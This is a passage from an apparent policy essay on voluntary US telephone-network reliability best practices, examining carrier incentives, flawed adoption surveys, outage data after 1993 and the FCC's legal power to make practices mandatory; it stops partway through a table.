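It is hard to verify whether a company follows the list. Two carriers could both truthfully report that they follow practice 0532, even if one audits every circuit each quarter and the other looked at a sample four years ago. Any survey of adoption has this problem, because the answers depend on how each company interprets the wording. To check practice 0566, an inspector would need meeting minutes more than a network map.

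When the FCC later built a rule on circuit audits for companies that serve 911 centres, it had to supply the details that the practice lacked. Companies certify each year whether they have done the audit, which removes the doubt about "periodically". The FCC (2018) counts circuits as physically diverse only if they have "more than one physical route between end points" and no common point where one failure would disable both. The FCC (2015) still had to revise the rule to remove ambiguities in the instructions for certifying alternatives to the audit.

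Carriers may not mind that the practices are hard to convert into binding rules. The steering committee says one purpose of its work is to "help minimize the number of agency rule-makings and mandates", and ATIS argues that making the practices compulsory would defeat their intent. This gives the people who maintain the list a reason to keep it vague, but doesn't prove that they do so deliberately. Practice 0575 came through the same system and is specific enough to check, so drafters are at least partly choosing how vague to make each practice.

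## Why would a carrier follow a practice that nobody enforces?

A carrier that ignores a best practice breaks no law, so it needs some other reason to follow one. The obvious reason is that outages cost it money. A carrier gains from a practice that makes an outage less likely if the fall in probability, multiplied by the carrier's own loss from an outage, exceeds the cost of the practice.

A carrier may have no financial reason to follow a practice that would benefit society. In an invented example, a practice costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a major outage by 2 percentage points. An outage would cost the carrier $20 million in repairs, refunds and lost customers. It would cost society $100 million, including the carrier's losses and those of everyone who couldn't work, trade or call an ambulance.

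| | Loss from one outage | Expected saving per year | Cost per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | $20 million | $400,000 | $1 million | $600,000 loss |
| Society | $100 million | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million gain |

The carrier declines, and society forgoes a gain of $1 million a year. If the practice cost less than $400,000, the carrier would adopt it on its own. If it cost between $400,000 and $2 million, society would benefit but the carrier would not. The FCC's public safety bureau made this kind of market-failure argument about cybersecurity in a 2017 white paper.

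### Customers, contracts and the regulator's attention

*Reply Comments of the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions* (2012), filed with the FCC after a derecho (a violent windstorm) disrupted telephone service across several regions in June 2012, argues that carriers improve reliability because the marketplace demands it, and that this demand gives them enough reason to invest. For the practice in the example to pay for itself, an outage would have to cost the carrier more than $50 million, so the outage would have to drive away another $30 million worth of business.

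A carrier could follow a voluntary practice to avoid losing customers, but only if customers knew which carriers were unreliable. ATIS (2025) opposed a proposal to publish outage data so that consumers could "vote with their feet" for networks that invest in reliability. It argued that attackers could use the reports to learn the location and condition of equipment. This objection is serious, but withholding the data weakens the market argument, because customers can't reward reliability they can't compare.

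Business customers have much more bargaining power than households and can protect themselves better. *Comments of the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions* (2022) describes the contracts under which mobile carriers buy backhaul, the links between cell sites and the rest of the network. These contracts set service levels and can impose financial penalties for missing them.

The FCC can also put some pressure on carriers without a rule. According to the law-firm note *FCC Again Takes to Bully Pulpit to Urge Network Reliability Best Practices*, its public safety bureau regularly reviews outage reports to find deficiencies in companies' practices.

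### When the neighbours take no precautions

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied precautions whose value depends on what others do. Their main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen every bag its own passengers check in and still load a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag that started in Malta and passed through Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected it. Screening therefore improves an airline's safety less if other airlines don't screen.

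Their model also fits telephone networks, because faults and attacks can cross from one carrier to another. Suppose the invented carrier has one identical neighbour. The practice removes the whole 2 percent risk of an outage that starts in a carrier's own network, but an unprotected neighbour adds a 1 percent risk of a failure that spreads from its network. As in Kunreuther and Heal's model, two failures do no more damage than one. The carrier's expected costs per year are then:

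| | Neighbour adopts | Neighbour does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier adopts | Cost of the practice | Cost of the practice plus $200,000 |
| Carrier does not adopt | $400,000 | $596,000 |

The last figure is $400,000 for the carrier's own risk plus $196,000 for the neighbour's, which counts only if the carrier has not already had an outage of its own. Adopting the practice saves the carrier $400,000 if the neighbour adopts it too, but only $396,000 if the neighbour doesn't. What the two carriers do depends on the price:

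- Below $396,000, both adopt, whatever each expects of the other.
- Between $396,000 and $400,000, each adopts only if it expects the other to, so either both adopt or neither does.
- Between $400,000 and $596,000, neither adopts, although both would be better off if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- Above $596,000, neither adopts, and they would not gain even from a binding agreement.

When two neighbouring carriers are deciding whether to follow a practice, one adopts it alone only if their costs differ. If the practice would cost a large carrier $300,000 and a small one $1 million, the large carrier adopts it and the small one doesn't. The large carrier still has an expected loss of $200,000 a year from the small carrier's failures.

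At the original price of $1 million, neither carrier adopts. But if each carrier's outage costs society $100 million, adoption by both would save society $2.98 million a year per carrier, up from $2 million. Even if the carriers cooperated with each other, they would not capture all of this saving, because most of the loss from an outage falls on their customers.

The range of costs in which each carrier waits for the other is only $4,000 wide, so one careless neighbour hardly matters when outages are rare. The range is wider in Kunreuther and Heal's illustration because they use risks of 20 and 10 percent. Having many careless neighbours also matters much more. In their version for computer networks, one infected machine can infect all the others, so the value of protecting one machine falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. Telephone signaling is closer to this than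 to baggage, because a bomb explodes once but a faulty message can set off failures in many places. With 50 unprotected neighbours, each adding a 1 percent risk, the practice would save the carrier only about $242,000 a year. If the practice cost between that and $400,000 a year, the carrier's decision would depend on what it expected the others to do.

Kunreuther and Heal consider several remedies. A court could make whoever caused a failure pay for all the damage, but tracing the cause can be slow and expensive, as it was with the Pan Am bomb. A regulator could fine companies that don't invest. In the two-carrier example, the fine would have to exceed $604,000 a year to persuade a carrier to adopt the $1 million practice when its neighbour had not. A trade association could require the precaution and let members refuse to deal with companies that don't take it. CTIA certifies mobile carriers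 that meet its standards for disaster planning, but a carrier can hardly refuse calls from an uncertified network when its own customers expect to reach everyone.

In some cases, a few early adopters can tip the rest into following. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives the conditions for this when the companies differ. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* adds that once every apartment in a building has a sprinkler, nobody has a reason to remove one. Telephone precautions are less durable, because backup circuits tend to lose their separate routes over time and a carrier has to keep paying to maintain the separation.

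### How the threat of a rule changes the sum

A carrier that declines a voluntary practice may later have to obey a rule. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled this choice for polluters negotiating with a regulator under the threat of legislation. They found that when the regulator negotiates with a single firm, there is always a possible voluntary agreement that benefits both sides. The more likely legislation is, the more the firm generally agrees to cut pollution. Voluntary agreements can also cost firms less than legislation because firms have more choice in how to meet them.

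Taken alone again, the invented carrier loses $600,000 a year by adopting the $1 million practice. Suppose a mandate would cost it $1.5 million because of paperwork and a narrower choice of methods, for a net loss of $1.1 million. If adopting the practice now were certain to prevent the mandate, the carrier should adopt it once it thinks the chance of a mandate is above 55 percent. If the mandate would cost $3 million, a 23 percent chance would be enough. If the mandate would cost no more than the voluntary practice, the carrier would lose nothing by waiting, so the threat works only because carriers expect a rule to cost more than volunteering.

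The threat of a binding rule works less well on a whole industry. A rule would apply to every carrier, so each would prefer the others to pay for preventing it. A carrier whose adoption reduced the chance of a rule by 10 percentage points would spend $600,000 to save $110,000 in expected costs. Segerson and Miceli also found that this free-riding can make a voluntary agreement less likely.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that companies can head off a campaign for regulation by volunteering some improvement first, because campaigning takes consumers time and money. The improvement only has to be large enough to make a campaign not worth the trouble, which may be less than a rule would require. In data on toxic chemicals, the economists found that companies cut their releases when the threat of regulation grew, using membership of conservation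 groups to measure the threat. Carriers might be able to do even less than chemical companies, because outsiders can measure a chemical release more easily than they can check whether a carrier audits its circuits.

The FCC made such a threat within a year of setting up its first reliability council. In October 1992 a Sprint switching station flooded, and 1.6 million people in the Southeast lost service. Rival long-distance carriers offered to help but objected to any formal mutual aid pact, which some said did not belong in a competitive market. In December FCC chairman Alfred Sikes told the council that a pact needed "careful consideration and concrete results". Outside the meeting, he said that if the industry did not act, the FCC might mandate one for the lines serving 911 centres, airports, nuclear facilities and military sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mutual Aid Pact Urged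 for Phone Providers*.

A working group of the FCC's council reported that most service providers had mutual aid agreements by 1996. Sikes's warning may have helped, but the figure includes informal agreements, and carriers had been willing to help one another informally before he spoke. The council adopted a model agreement under NRIC VI, more than ten years after the warning, and the FCC described it as one that carriers "can elect to enter". Mobile carriers wrote their own mutual aid framework in 2016. In *Resilient Networks; Disruptions to Communications* (2021), the FCC asked whether to turn some or all of that framework into rules.

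The ATIS steering committee openly wants to keep the number of rules down, and it has a regulatory subcommittee that follows and responds to local, state and federal proposals, as Maxwell and colleagues' theory would predict. A carrier that wants to prevent a rule has a reason to make its voluntary measures work, so this doesn't mean the practices are a sham. But the carrier has that reason only while it believes a rule is possible.

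Industry can also influence how credible the threat of regulation is. Glachant (2004) modelled voluntary agreements that are hard to enforce, made under threat from a legislature that polluters can lobby. He found that such agreements never achieve the best outcome for society, although Segerson and Miceli had found that they could if the threat was strong enough. In some cases, they still do better than the law that the lobbied legislature would pass. Voluntary practices for telephone reliability should therefore be compared with the rule the FCC would actually adopt after hearing from carriers and its industry-led council. Segerson (2018) notes that some scholars expect voluntary approaches to work best under a strong regulatory threat, an idea that also underlies the regulatory pyramid, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and keeps harsher measures in reserve.

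### ATIS's case against mandates

ATIS objects to mandatory practices mainly because networks differ too much. On its best-practices website, it argues that trying to identify practices that every company should have to follow would be "very impractical, if not impossible". A CSRIC working group reached a similar conclusion in 2011, noting that companies differ in their activities, resources and capabilities even within one part of the industry.

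This is a strong argument against making all thousand or so practices compulsory, but the FCC could still require a few of them from the companies for which they make sense. For example, it could require separate circuits for 911 centres but not for every office building. ATIS's argument is stronger for backup power, where the right choice can depend on a site's space, weight limits, lease and local permits. Even there, a rule could let a carrier use another method if the carrier can show that it gives similar protection.

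ATIS also wants compliance to stay voluntary so that old and new technologies can coexist. A rule written for one generation of equipment may be useless or harmful for the next, and carriers may have to spend money on compliance instead of improvements. Verizon told the FCC in 2012 that best practices develop through repeated revision and so "cannot be readily translated into prescriptive rules".

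The best reply is to define the duty by what a service must do. In rules for internet-based 911, ATIS (2025) itself similarly supported defining the covered companies by the function they perform, and warned against "overly specific, static terminology". It still opposed making particular functional equivalents compulsory. A functional rule lasts longer, but an inspector may find it harder to check than a rule that specifies two databases in two cities.

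According to ATIS, mandates would affect prices, business models and companies' ability to take part in the industry. T-Mobile said in 2012 that a carrier forced to buy backup power might have to give up new cell sites that would improve coverage. The carrier might also have to put equipment at a site that a storm never touches, when portable generators could go wherever they were needed.

The FCC should count these costs before it writes a rule. But a carrier's prices leave out the losses that its outages impose on other people, which were $80 million per outage in the invented example. A rule that covers all competitors also lets a careful carrier recover its costs without losing customers to a cheaper rival that takes no precautions. Small carriers may need help to pay. ATIS suggested something close to this in its response to the FCC's 2021 proposals, when the agency was considering compulsory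 status reports during disasters. It argued that if the FCC really needed reports from small carriers, the agency could impose duties on a similar basis to those it had placed on carriers receiving federal funds in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands.

ATIS's last argument is that companies contribute their experience to voluntary projects because the results are not compulsory, and that mandates have a "chilling effect" on such work. ATIS (2016) gave the same warning about the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency. The concern is plausible, because an engineer who describes a useful but expensive procedure to a working group might later see the FCC require her employer to follow it.

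Mandatory reporting, however, evidently did not stop carriers from sharing information about outages. The 1996 working group found that only local and long-distance carriers, which already had to report large outages to the FCC, shared information about outages and their causes with the rest of the industry. The *Outage and Intrusion Information Sharing Report*, by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), noted that the FCC's system was the only one it examined that required reporting, and that the public could read the reports. These carriers also had older industry forums in which to share information.

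ATIS's defence of voluntary disaster reporting depends partly on mandatory outage reporting. When the FCC worried in 2021 that some carriers were not taking part in the voluntary system, ATIS replied that those carriers still had to report their outages under the compulsory one. The argument that voluntary schemes encourage candour is stronger for drafting best practices than for reporting, because a suggestion made in a working group could become a new and expensive duty, while a report describes a failure that has already happened.

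## How widely are the best practices followed, and do they prevent outages?

The public record doesn't show what share of carriers follow the best practices. The FCC's councils surveyed companies several times between 1995 and 2005, but they usually asked about something else or published too little for anyone to work out a rate. Whether the practices prevent outages is even less certain, although the FCC has collected much of the data that could help settle this.

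### What the surveys asked

The best-documented survey took place in 1995, when the second Network Reliability Council's Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team asked companies how they monitored their networks, analysed failures and warned customers. The council asked the largest companies in each part of the industry, which together served more than 90 percent of subscribers, to name a contact. Three refused. Bell Communications Research (Bellcore), which had helped investigate the 1991 signaling failures, sent out the questionnaire under a non-disclosure agreement and extended the deadline from the end of April to the end of August to get more replies. The team received 39 completed questionnaires.

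| Type of company | Named a contact | Completed the questionnaire | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local telephone | 13 | 13 | 100% |
| Long-distance | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Satellite | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| Wireless | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| Cable television | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Total | 55 | 39 | 71% |

This is a good response for a voluntary survey, except from the cable companies, so the team added interviews to fill that gap. But none of the twelve questions was about whether a company followed any particular best practice. The closest were about disaster plans and mutual aid, which some of the practices also cover. Bellcore removed the companies' names, and the team summarised most answers by type of company, often as just "Yes" or "No - majority". The results show that most mobile carriers had mutual aid agreements, but not how many carriers had them or which ones.

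In its *Data Request Questionnaires*, the Network Reliability Council collected nearly all the data needed to study whether the practices work. It asked local carriers for the location and size of every switch they ran, and for a list of every unplanned total switch failure that lasted five minutes or more in 1993 and 1994, with its cause. This would have captured many failures too small for the FCC's reporting rule. However, the council didn't ask which practices a carrier followed, and it promised to combine the answers by industry, not by company. It therefore couldn't compare the failures of carriers that followed a practice with those of carriers that didn't.

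Scoggin (1996), in *On another topic*, told a mailing list of network operators about a survey of which practices carriers had adopted, how fully, and whether they thought the practices were worth the cost. He wrote that the FCC's Office of Engineering and Technology had published the results. Scoggin, who worked for an electricity company, had read about the survey in another document and was still trying to get the report. He also put the survey five years after the council wrote its practices, which can't be right, because the first ones date from 1993. His message is some evidence that the survey took place, but he gave no figures.

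Later surveys reached fewer companies or chose them less carefully. In 1999 a council subcommittee wanted to know what internet, cable, satellite and paging companies recorded about outages. One of its members looked for internet providers by posting *Survey* (1999) to a mailing list for operators. Providers whose staff read such a list and volunteer for a reliability survey probably take more care than those whose staff do neither.

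Three councils, NRIC IV, V and VII, surveyed companies on how effective the practices were. NRIC's *Focus Group 3 Final Report* (2005) has a chart of how many companies or people responded each time. Its scale stops at 40, and a label marks a 52 percent increase. Even 40 respondents would be a small part of an industry with hundreds of local carriers. The presentation gives no adoption rates, but it reports that participants' interest waned towards the end and that some raised "concerns of regulation". Those concerns could distort the answers in either direction. A carrier that admits it ignores a practice gives the FCC a reason to make it compulsory, but if every carrier claims to follow it, the FCC can conclude that a rule would cost them little.

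NRIC's *Effectiveness of Best Practices for Emergency Communications* (2005) describes how a group working on emergency calls used keyword searches to find 58 relevant practices. The group used its own judgment to rate each one on how widely companies used it, how much it helped, and how feasible it was for its cost. It then sorted the practices into those that were effective, those that needed changes, and those the council should delete. The council called this a survey, but it was closer to an expert review. The published categories combine adoption with usefulness, so a practice could be rated effective without being common.

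### The anti-botnet code and the 2014 request for comment

A botnet is a group of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. In 2012, CSRIC produced a voluntary code of conduct for internet providers on dealing with infections on customers' computers. To take part, a provider had to take at least one action in each of five areas: educating customers, detecting infections, notifying the people affected, helping them remove the infection, and working with other companies.

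Adoption of an anti-malware code is easier to count than adoption of a thousand separate practices, since a provider either signs up or doesn't. But the count shows little about what providers do, because one could meet its commitments by publishing a help page on viruses and another by telephoning every infected customer. To find out whether the code worked, someone would have to compare infection rates among the customers of participating and non-participating providers.

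In 2014, the FCC asked for public comment on how far companies had carried out the code and CSRIC's other cybersecurity recommendations, including those on internet routing. The replies can't be used to calculate an adoption rate because commenting was voluntary and open to anyone, and companies with good programmes had more reason to reply than those with nothing to describe.

### How a survey can turn 40 percent into 83 percent

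As a made-up example, suppose 100 carriers would all benefit from a certain practice, but only 40 follow it. A council sends all 100 a voluntary survey. Of the 40 that follow the practice, 30 answer, but only 15 of the other 60 do. Nine of those 15 tick "not applicable", and the council leaves them out when it calculates the adoption rate.

| | Follow the practice | Do not follow it | Apparent adoption rate |
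|---|---|---|---|
| All carriers | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Carriers that answer | 30 | 15 | 67% |
| After removing "not applicable" | 30 | 6 | 83% |

The council reports that 83 percent of carriers follow the practice, more than double the true figure, although nobody has lied. The nine carriers may believe that the practice doesn't suit them, and ATIS leaves that decision to each company. In a real survey, some companies will be right that a practice doesn't suit them, since a company with no underground cable can ignore advice on protecting it. But a company that finds a practice too expensive can give the same answer.

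A more careful council would publish, next to the rate, how many carriers didn't reply and how many answered "not applicable." In this example, at least 30 of the 100 carriers follow the practice and at least 15 don't, so the true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 85 percent, depending on the 55 that didn't reply. The range would be narrower for the 1995 survey because a larger share of companies answered. If all 39 respondents had a disaster plan, at least 71 percent of the 55 companies surveyed had one.

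Even a complete survey of large companies could mislead, because large companies can spread the cost of a practice over more customers. If ten carriers serve 90 percent of the public and all ten follow a practice, an official can truthfully say that it protects 90 percent of customers, even if hundreds of small carriers ignore it. In *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Voluntary Adoption of Network Reliability* (2017), published 24 years after the first council's list, the FCC was still urging small and rural providers to review the practices and consider adopting them.

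### What the outage reports could reveal

In 1994, the FCC began requiring carriers to review the relevant best practices in their final outage reports, which provided a better way to measure adoption. It also intended to use these reviews to judge whether the practices were reducing outages.

Outage reports avoid several weaknesses of a survey. A carrier with a large enough outage has to file one, so careless carriers can't leave themselves out. The questions concern a particular failure, which makes "not applicable" harder to defend. If a digger cuts one cable and disconnects both of a 911 centre's circuits, the carrier can hardly argue that the practice on auditing separate routes was irrelevant. The FCC can also check the carrier's answer against the root cause given in the same report and follow the answers from year to year.

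Suppose 50 reports describe failures of this kind, and in 35 the carrier admits it hadn't checked the routes for at least a year. The FCC would then know that carriers had neglected the audit in 70 percent of these failures, and which carriers they were. No published council survey is as specific.

But the reports cover only failures. If a carrier audits its routes and fixes a problem before it causes an outage, it has nothing to report, so the reports don't show that the practice worked. The 70 percent in the example therefore can't be treated as the rate of neglect across the industry. Carriers also assess their own compliance, and a company facing angry customers has a reason to emphasize the practices it followed.

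The public could read these reports until the FCC's new rules took effect in 2005. The FCC now keeps them confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders can no longer see what carriers write about best practices. The change also affected the industry's own analysts. According to ATIS's *Network Reliability Steering Committee 2008-2009 Biennial Report* (2010), the steering committee now works from a smaller set of data that its members volunteer. The report calls this set "statistically significant", but even a large sample can be unrepresentative if companies choose whether to contribute.

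Most of what remains public is summaries and advice. ATIS publishes studies of particular kinds of outage. The FCC's *Network Reliability Resources* describes lessons from outages the agency has examined and recommends practices that "could help prevent or mitigate similar outages". This is a reasonable engineering judgment, but the FCC hasn't measured how many outages the practices prevented.

### Outages from 1993 to 2001

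Supporters of the practices have made a stronger claim. In *The Role of Best Practices in Protecting the Public Communications Infrastructure* (2003), Karl Rauscher told a standards conference that "when implemented, Best Practices are effective". He worked for the equipment maker Lucent and had chaired council groups that wrote practices, so he knew the subject well but was partly assessing his own work. His main evidence was the steering committee's record of large outages reported to the FCC.

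Rauscher's slides give the number of large outages in each of the 35 quarters from the start of 1993 to September 2001. The total is 1,507, or about 43 a quarter, and the quarterly counts range from 28 to 55. Chance alone would produce about this much variation. If outages happen independently at a steady rate, the variance of the counts (roughly, the average squared distance from the mean) should be close to the mean, and here the variance is 42 and the mean is 43. The variance would have been far higher if the number of outages had halved or doubled over the period, so the number changed little in the first eight or so years of the practices.

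A flat number of outages can mean that reliability has improved if the network is growing, and Rauscher plotted the outages next to the growth in telephone lines and calls. If a network grows by a third and has the same number of outages, its outages per line fall by a quarter. The comparison supports his claim that reliability improved, but it doesn't show that the practices were responsible, because better equipment could have had the same effect.

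The count also treats a half-hour failure in one city the same as a day-long failure across several states. The steering committee therefore calculates an outage index, which gives more weight to larger and longer outages. In Rauscher's figures, the index ranges from 223 in the mildest quarter to 675 in the worst.

In the last quarter of 1998, the index was the second highest on record, and there were more outages than in any earlier fourth quarter, according to the steering committee's report, which Donelan (1999) summarised for other network operators in *NRIC*. The average time between outages was 2.0 days, or about 46 outages in the quarter. That is only slightly above the long-run average, so the quarter stood out mainly for how serious its outages were.

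Outages caused by procedural errors, which are mistakes by staff or contractors in carrying out a job, were increasing in both number and impact. Power failures at switching offices were also increasing. Both had contributed to AT&T's New York outage in 1991. The industry had now had five years to apply the first council's advice, so either many carriers weren't following it or it wasn't enough.

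SS7 outages, however, continued to fall. This is the most encouraging trend for the practices, because signaling failures were a major reason the council was created. But the 1991 failures had also embarrassed carriers and their suppliers, giving them strong reasons to fix the software and test it properly even without a council's advice.

Donelan objected to the FCC's definition of a reportable outage, particularly for data services. A carrier could therefore have a good record in the telephone statistics even if its internet customers had many outages. In a 1997 study, Kuhn sorted the failures in the FCC's reports by cause. This helped identify where carriers needed better practices, but he didn't compare carriers that followed a practice with those that didn't.

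### Outages after 2005

The later figures look much worse, partly because the FCC changed what it counted. From 2005, wireless, satellite, paging and cable telephone companies had to report outages as well. The main reporting threshold became 900,000 user-minutes, which an outage affecting 30,000 customers reaches in half an hour. Carriers also had to report failures of DS3 lines, high-capacity links that can each carry 672 telephone calls. The number of reports rose substantially, so the figures before and after 2005 can't be combined into one trend.

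The FCC was concerned about the growing number of DS3 outages, and the steering committee set up a study in December 2007 with eight service providers and one equipment supplier. ATIS reports that DS3 outages grew by 3.2 percent a month between January 2005 and October 2007, a rate that would nearly triple their number over the period. The typical outage lasted eight hours and affected 11 lines.

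Not all of this increase means that networks were getting worse. About 17 percent of the outages were "sympathy" reports, which a carrier files when a failure began in someone else's network, so one fault can appear more than once. The number of DS3 lines was also growing, which the group's study took into account. Companies may also have become better at reporting outages as they got used to the new rules.

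The study also found that about 70 percent of the detailed causes were listed as "other". This seriously hinders learning whether the practices work, since nobody can match an outage to a practice without knowing what went wrong. Practice 0422 asks network operators to collect data on failures and analyse their causes. Either many carriers weren't following it thoroughly, or the FCC's form offered too few choices. The group seems to have suspected both, because it recommended the practice to carriers and proposed ten new categories for the form.

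The group also recommended practices for managing cables, keeping spare parts and testing backups. However, its list of findings doesn't include how many of the eight service providers were already following them. The evidence for the recommendations depends heavily on that number. If most providers already followed the practices, that hadn't stopped the increase, but if few did, wider adoption might have helped.

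The steering committee has returned to the same subjects several times. ATIS lists studies prompted by significant increases in wireline and 911 outages in 2009, and studies of wireless outages in 2009 and 2012. It published further work on DS3 outages in 2013 and 2017. The 2017 study recommended more vigilance but found nothing else for carriers to do. A 2016 study of fibre cuts found no clear reason for their increase. These repeated studies give little support to a claim that the practices had solved the problems, though they don't prove that the earlier advice failed, because networks kept growing and changing.

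### How to find out whether a practice works

Outage trends don't show how much effect the practices have, because too much else changes at the same time. Carriers replace equipment, customers move to new services, and a bad hurricane season can cause more outages than several years of careful maintenance prevent. The size of any change also depends on how many carriers adopted the practices, which is unknown.

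Timing also makes it hard to judge whether the practices work, because the steering committee often starts a study after the number of outages rises above its normal limits. If some of the rise was due to chance, outages will probably fall over the next few quarters whatever carriers do, and any practice issued at the peak will seem to have worked.

Investigations of individual outages can be more convincing. After the 2012 derecho, the FCC concluded that carriers could have avoided many of the 911 failures by following best practices. But investigators rarely examine the carriers that ignored the same practices and had no trouble, and a study needs both groups to show whether the practices prevent outages.

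The FCC could use its outage reports to test whether audits prevent outages, with a case-control study like those doctors use for rare diseases. It would take cases in which a carrier lost both a circuit and its backup, find similar pairs of circuits that had stayed in service, and ask the carriers which pairs they had audited in the previous year. If they had audited 60 of 200 failed pairs and 120 of 200 working pairs, for example, that would suggest that audits help prevent these failures.

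| | Audited | Not audited | Odds of having been audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed pairs | 60 | 140 | 0.43 |
| Working pairs | 120 | 80 | 1.50 |

Dividing 0.43 by 1.50 gives about 0.29. Because such failures are rare, this would mean that audited pairs failed roughly 71 percent less often than unaudited ones. These numbers are invented too, and a real study would need to account for the many other things that careful carriers probably do well. Comparing pairs within the same carrier would remove much of this problem. The FCC would have to request new data on the working pairs, but it could keep each carrier's answers confidential and publish only the totals.

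A carrier could get stronger evidence of whether audits help by choosing at random which circuits to audit first. No carrier can check everything at once, so a random order needn't make the network less safe than the usual schedule. Large outages are too rare to give a quick answer, since the whole country had only about 43 a quarter in the 1990s, and they had many different causes. The carrier could instead measure how many circuit pairs still take separate routes after a year, as ATIS did in its small test. ATIS could have measured how much the audits helped by auditing half of a larger group every three months and leaving the other half alone.

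## What can the FCC lawfully require of carriers?

The FCC can turn a best practice into a mandate only if Congress has given it power over both the company and the subject. It has a lot of power over ordinary telephone service, less over internet access, and very little over the cloud companies and software suppliers that carriers now depend on. Most of its powers come from the Communications Act of 1934, which Congress has amended many times. The Act is divided into titles that cover different kinds of service.

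### From recommendation to rule

To make a council's practice binding, the FCC has to propose a rule, identify the statute that permits it, invite public comments, respond to the important ones and vote on a final text. A company that objects can then ask a federal appeals court to strike the rule down.

Even principles that the FCC adopts itself have little force without these steps. In 2005 it issued a policy statement saying that internet users were entitled to run the programs of their choice. The cable company Comcast later interfered with programs that let its customers exchange large files directly, and in 2008 the FCC decided that this violated the statement. It ordered Comcast to disclose how it managed its network but didn't impose a fine, because it had never based one on the statement before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FCC's Authority to Regulate Net*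 (2010). Comcast challenged the order in court, arguing among other things that the FCC had bypassed rulemaking and given it no fair notice. The court threw out the order because the FCC had no statute to support it, and didn't rule on those objections.

A best practice is weaker still, since the FCC's commissioners never vote on it.

### Telephone companies and radio licences

Title II of the Act covers common carriers, which offer to carry messages for anyone on general terms. A common carrier must provide service on reasonable request, at just and reasonable rates and without unreasonable discrimination. English law placed similar duties on innkeepers and ferrymen, and Congress applied them to railways in 1887 and to telephone companies in 1910. Judge David Tatel (2010), in *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, called the FCC's authority over services such as landline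 telephony "express and expansive". The FCC can also, after a hearing, order a common carrier to equip itself with adequate facilities for its service, which would arguably include a second cable route to a 911 centre.

Title III covers companies that use radio, including mobile carriers, which need an FCC licence. Mobile voice service comes under both titles, but mobile internet access comes only under Title III. In *Cellco Partnership v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Tatel (2012) explained what Title III allows. In 2011, the FCC had required mobile carriers to offer one another data roaming, which lets travelling customers go online through another carrier's network. Verizon, which brought the case as Cellco Partnership, its formal name, said the FCC had no power to do this.

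The court disagreed with Verizon. Section 303(b) of the Act lets the FCC prescribe "the nature of the service" that licence holders provide, and "prescribe" means to lay down a rule. Verizon was free not to sell mobile internet access at all, which answered its objection that the FCC was forcing it to provide a service. The FCC can also change existing licences by rule if the change serves the public interest.

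The FCC can't rely on the public interest alone, without a more specific power, and it can't fundamentally change a licence. The Act also forbids it from treating mobile internet providers as common carriers. The roaming rule survived because carriers only had to offer "commercially reasonable" terms and could negotiate each agreement separately. By the same reasoning, the FCC could probably require mobile carriers to keep their cell sites running for a set number of hours in a power cut. Such a rule would describe the service without telling carriers whom to serve or what to charge.

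Verizon and AT&T had also told the FCC that the roaming rule was unnecessary because carriers were already making agreements voluntarily. After receiving comments from about two dozen parties, the FCC found that carriers often failed to reach agreements, especially on the newer 3G networks, and it could answer the companies with that evidence. It would find a similar argument about most of the reliability practices much harder to answer, since it doesn't know how many carriers follow them.

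### Emergency calls and public safety

Congress has passed several laws on 911. In 1999 it told the FCC to make 911 the universal emergency number for landline and mobile phones. In 2008 it required internet telephone companies that connect to the public network to provide 911 service under FCC rules. The FCC had already ordered them to do so in 2005, but the new law gave that requirement a much stronger legal basis. A 2010 law on disability access lets the agency make rules to give disabled people reliable access to internet-based emergency networks.

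None of these laws sets a reliability standard for a carrier's whole network. They support an FCC rule most strongly when it concerns equipment that carries emergency calls or locates callers. A rule requiring separate circuits for 911 centres therefore has better legal support than the same rule for office buildings.

Section 4(o) of the Communications Act directs the FCC to investigate and study the use of wire and radio communications for "safety of life and property". This wording sounds broader and could describe nearly all the practices, but the section does not mention ordering carriers to fix problems. It is good support for collecting outage reports, and the FCC cited it among its grounds for the 2004 reporting rules, but it is much weaker support for telling a carrier how many generators to buy.

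### Ancillary authority

If no statute clearly covers a service, the FCC can try to rely on section 4(i), which lets it take actions "necessary in the execution of its functions". Courts call this ancillary authority. To use it, the FCC must be regulating an activity within its general subject matter under Title I, which covers communication by wire and radio. The rule must also be reasonably ancillary to a duty Congress has given the agency elsewhere.

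In 1968, the Supreme Court upheld FCC limits on where a cable company could show distant stations. The Communications Act didn't yet mention cable, but cable could undermine local broadcasting, which the FCC had an explicit duty to support. The FCC also won a case over its 1980 decision to make AT&T sell data-processing services through a separate company. Without the separation, AT&T could have made telephone customers pay part of the cost of its other business, and the FCC had a duty to keep telephone rates reasonable.

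In the Comcast case, the FCC had no such link. Comcast accepted that its internet service was communication by wire, so only the second requirement was in dispute. The FCC relied mainly on statements of policy, including the Act's goal of "rapid, efficient" communication at reasonable charges. Such statements can help a court interpret a power, but they don't create one. Tatel wrote that accepting the FCC's argument would "virtually free the Commission from its congressional tether". The FCC's lawyer had acknowledged in court that the same argument could one day support regulating the price of Comcast's internet service.

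A reliability rule for internet providers would need a better argument. Many telephone calls now travel over internet connections, so the FCC could argue that it must protect those connections to keep 911 working. Similar arguments won in the cable and AT&T cases. But this argument would probably fail for a rule that went far beyond what emergency calls need, such as a deadline for restoring video streaming.

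### What the FCC can require, by service

The table combines these powers. Its broadband entries reflect court decisions up to 2025, and entries marked as ancillary are less certain than the rest.

| Service | Main legal basis | What the FCC can require | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landline voice | Title II; 911 laws | Outage reports, reliable 911 circuits, adequate facilities, reasonable practices | The FCC must justify each rule with evidence |
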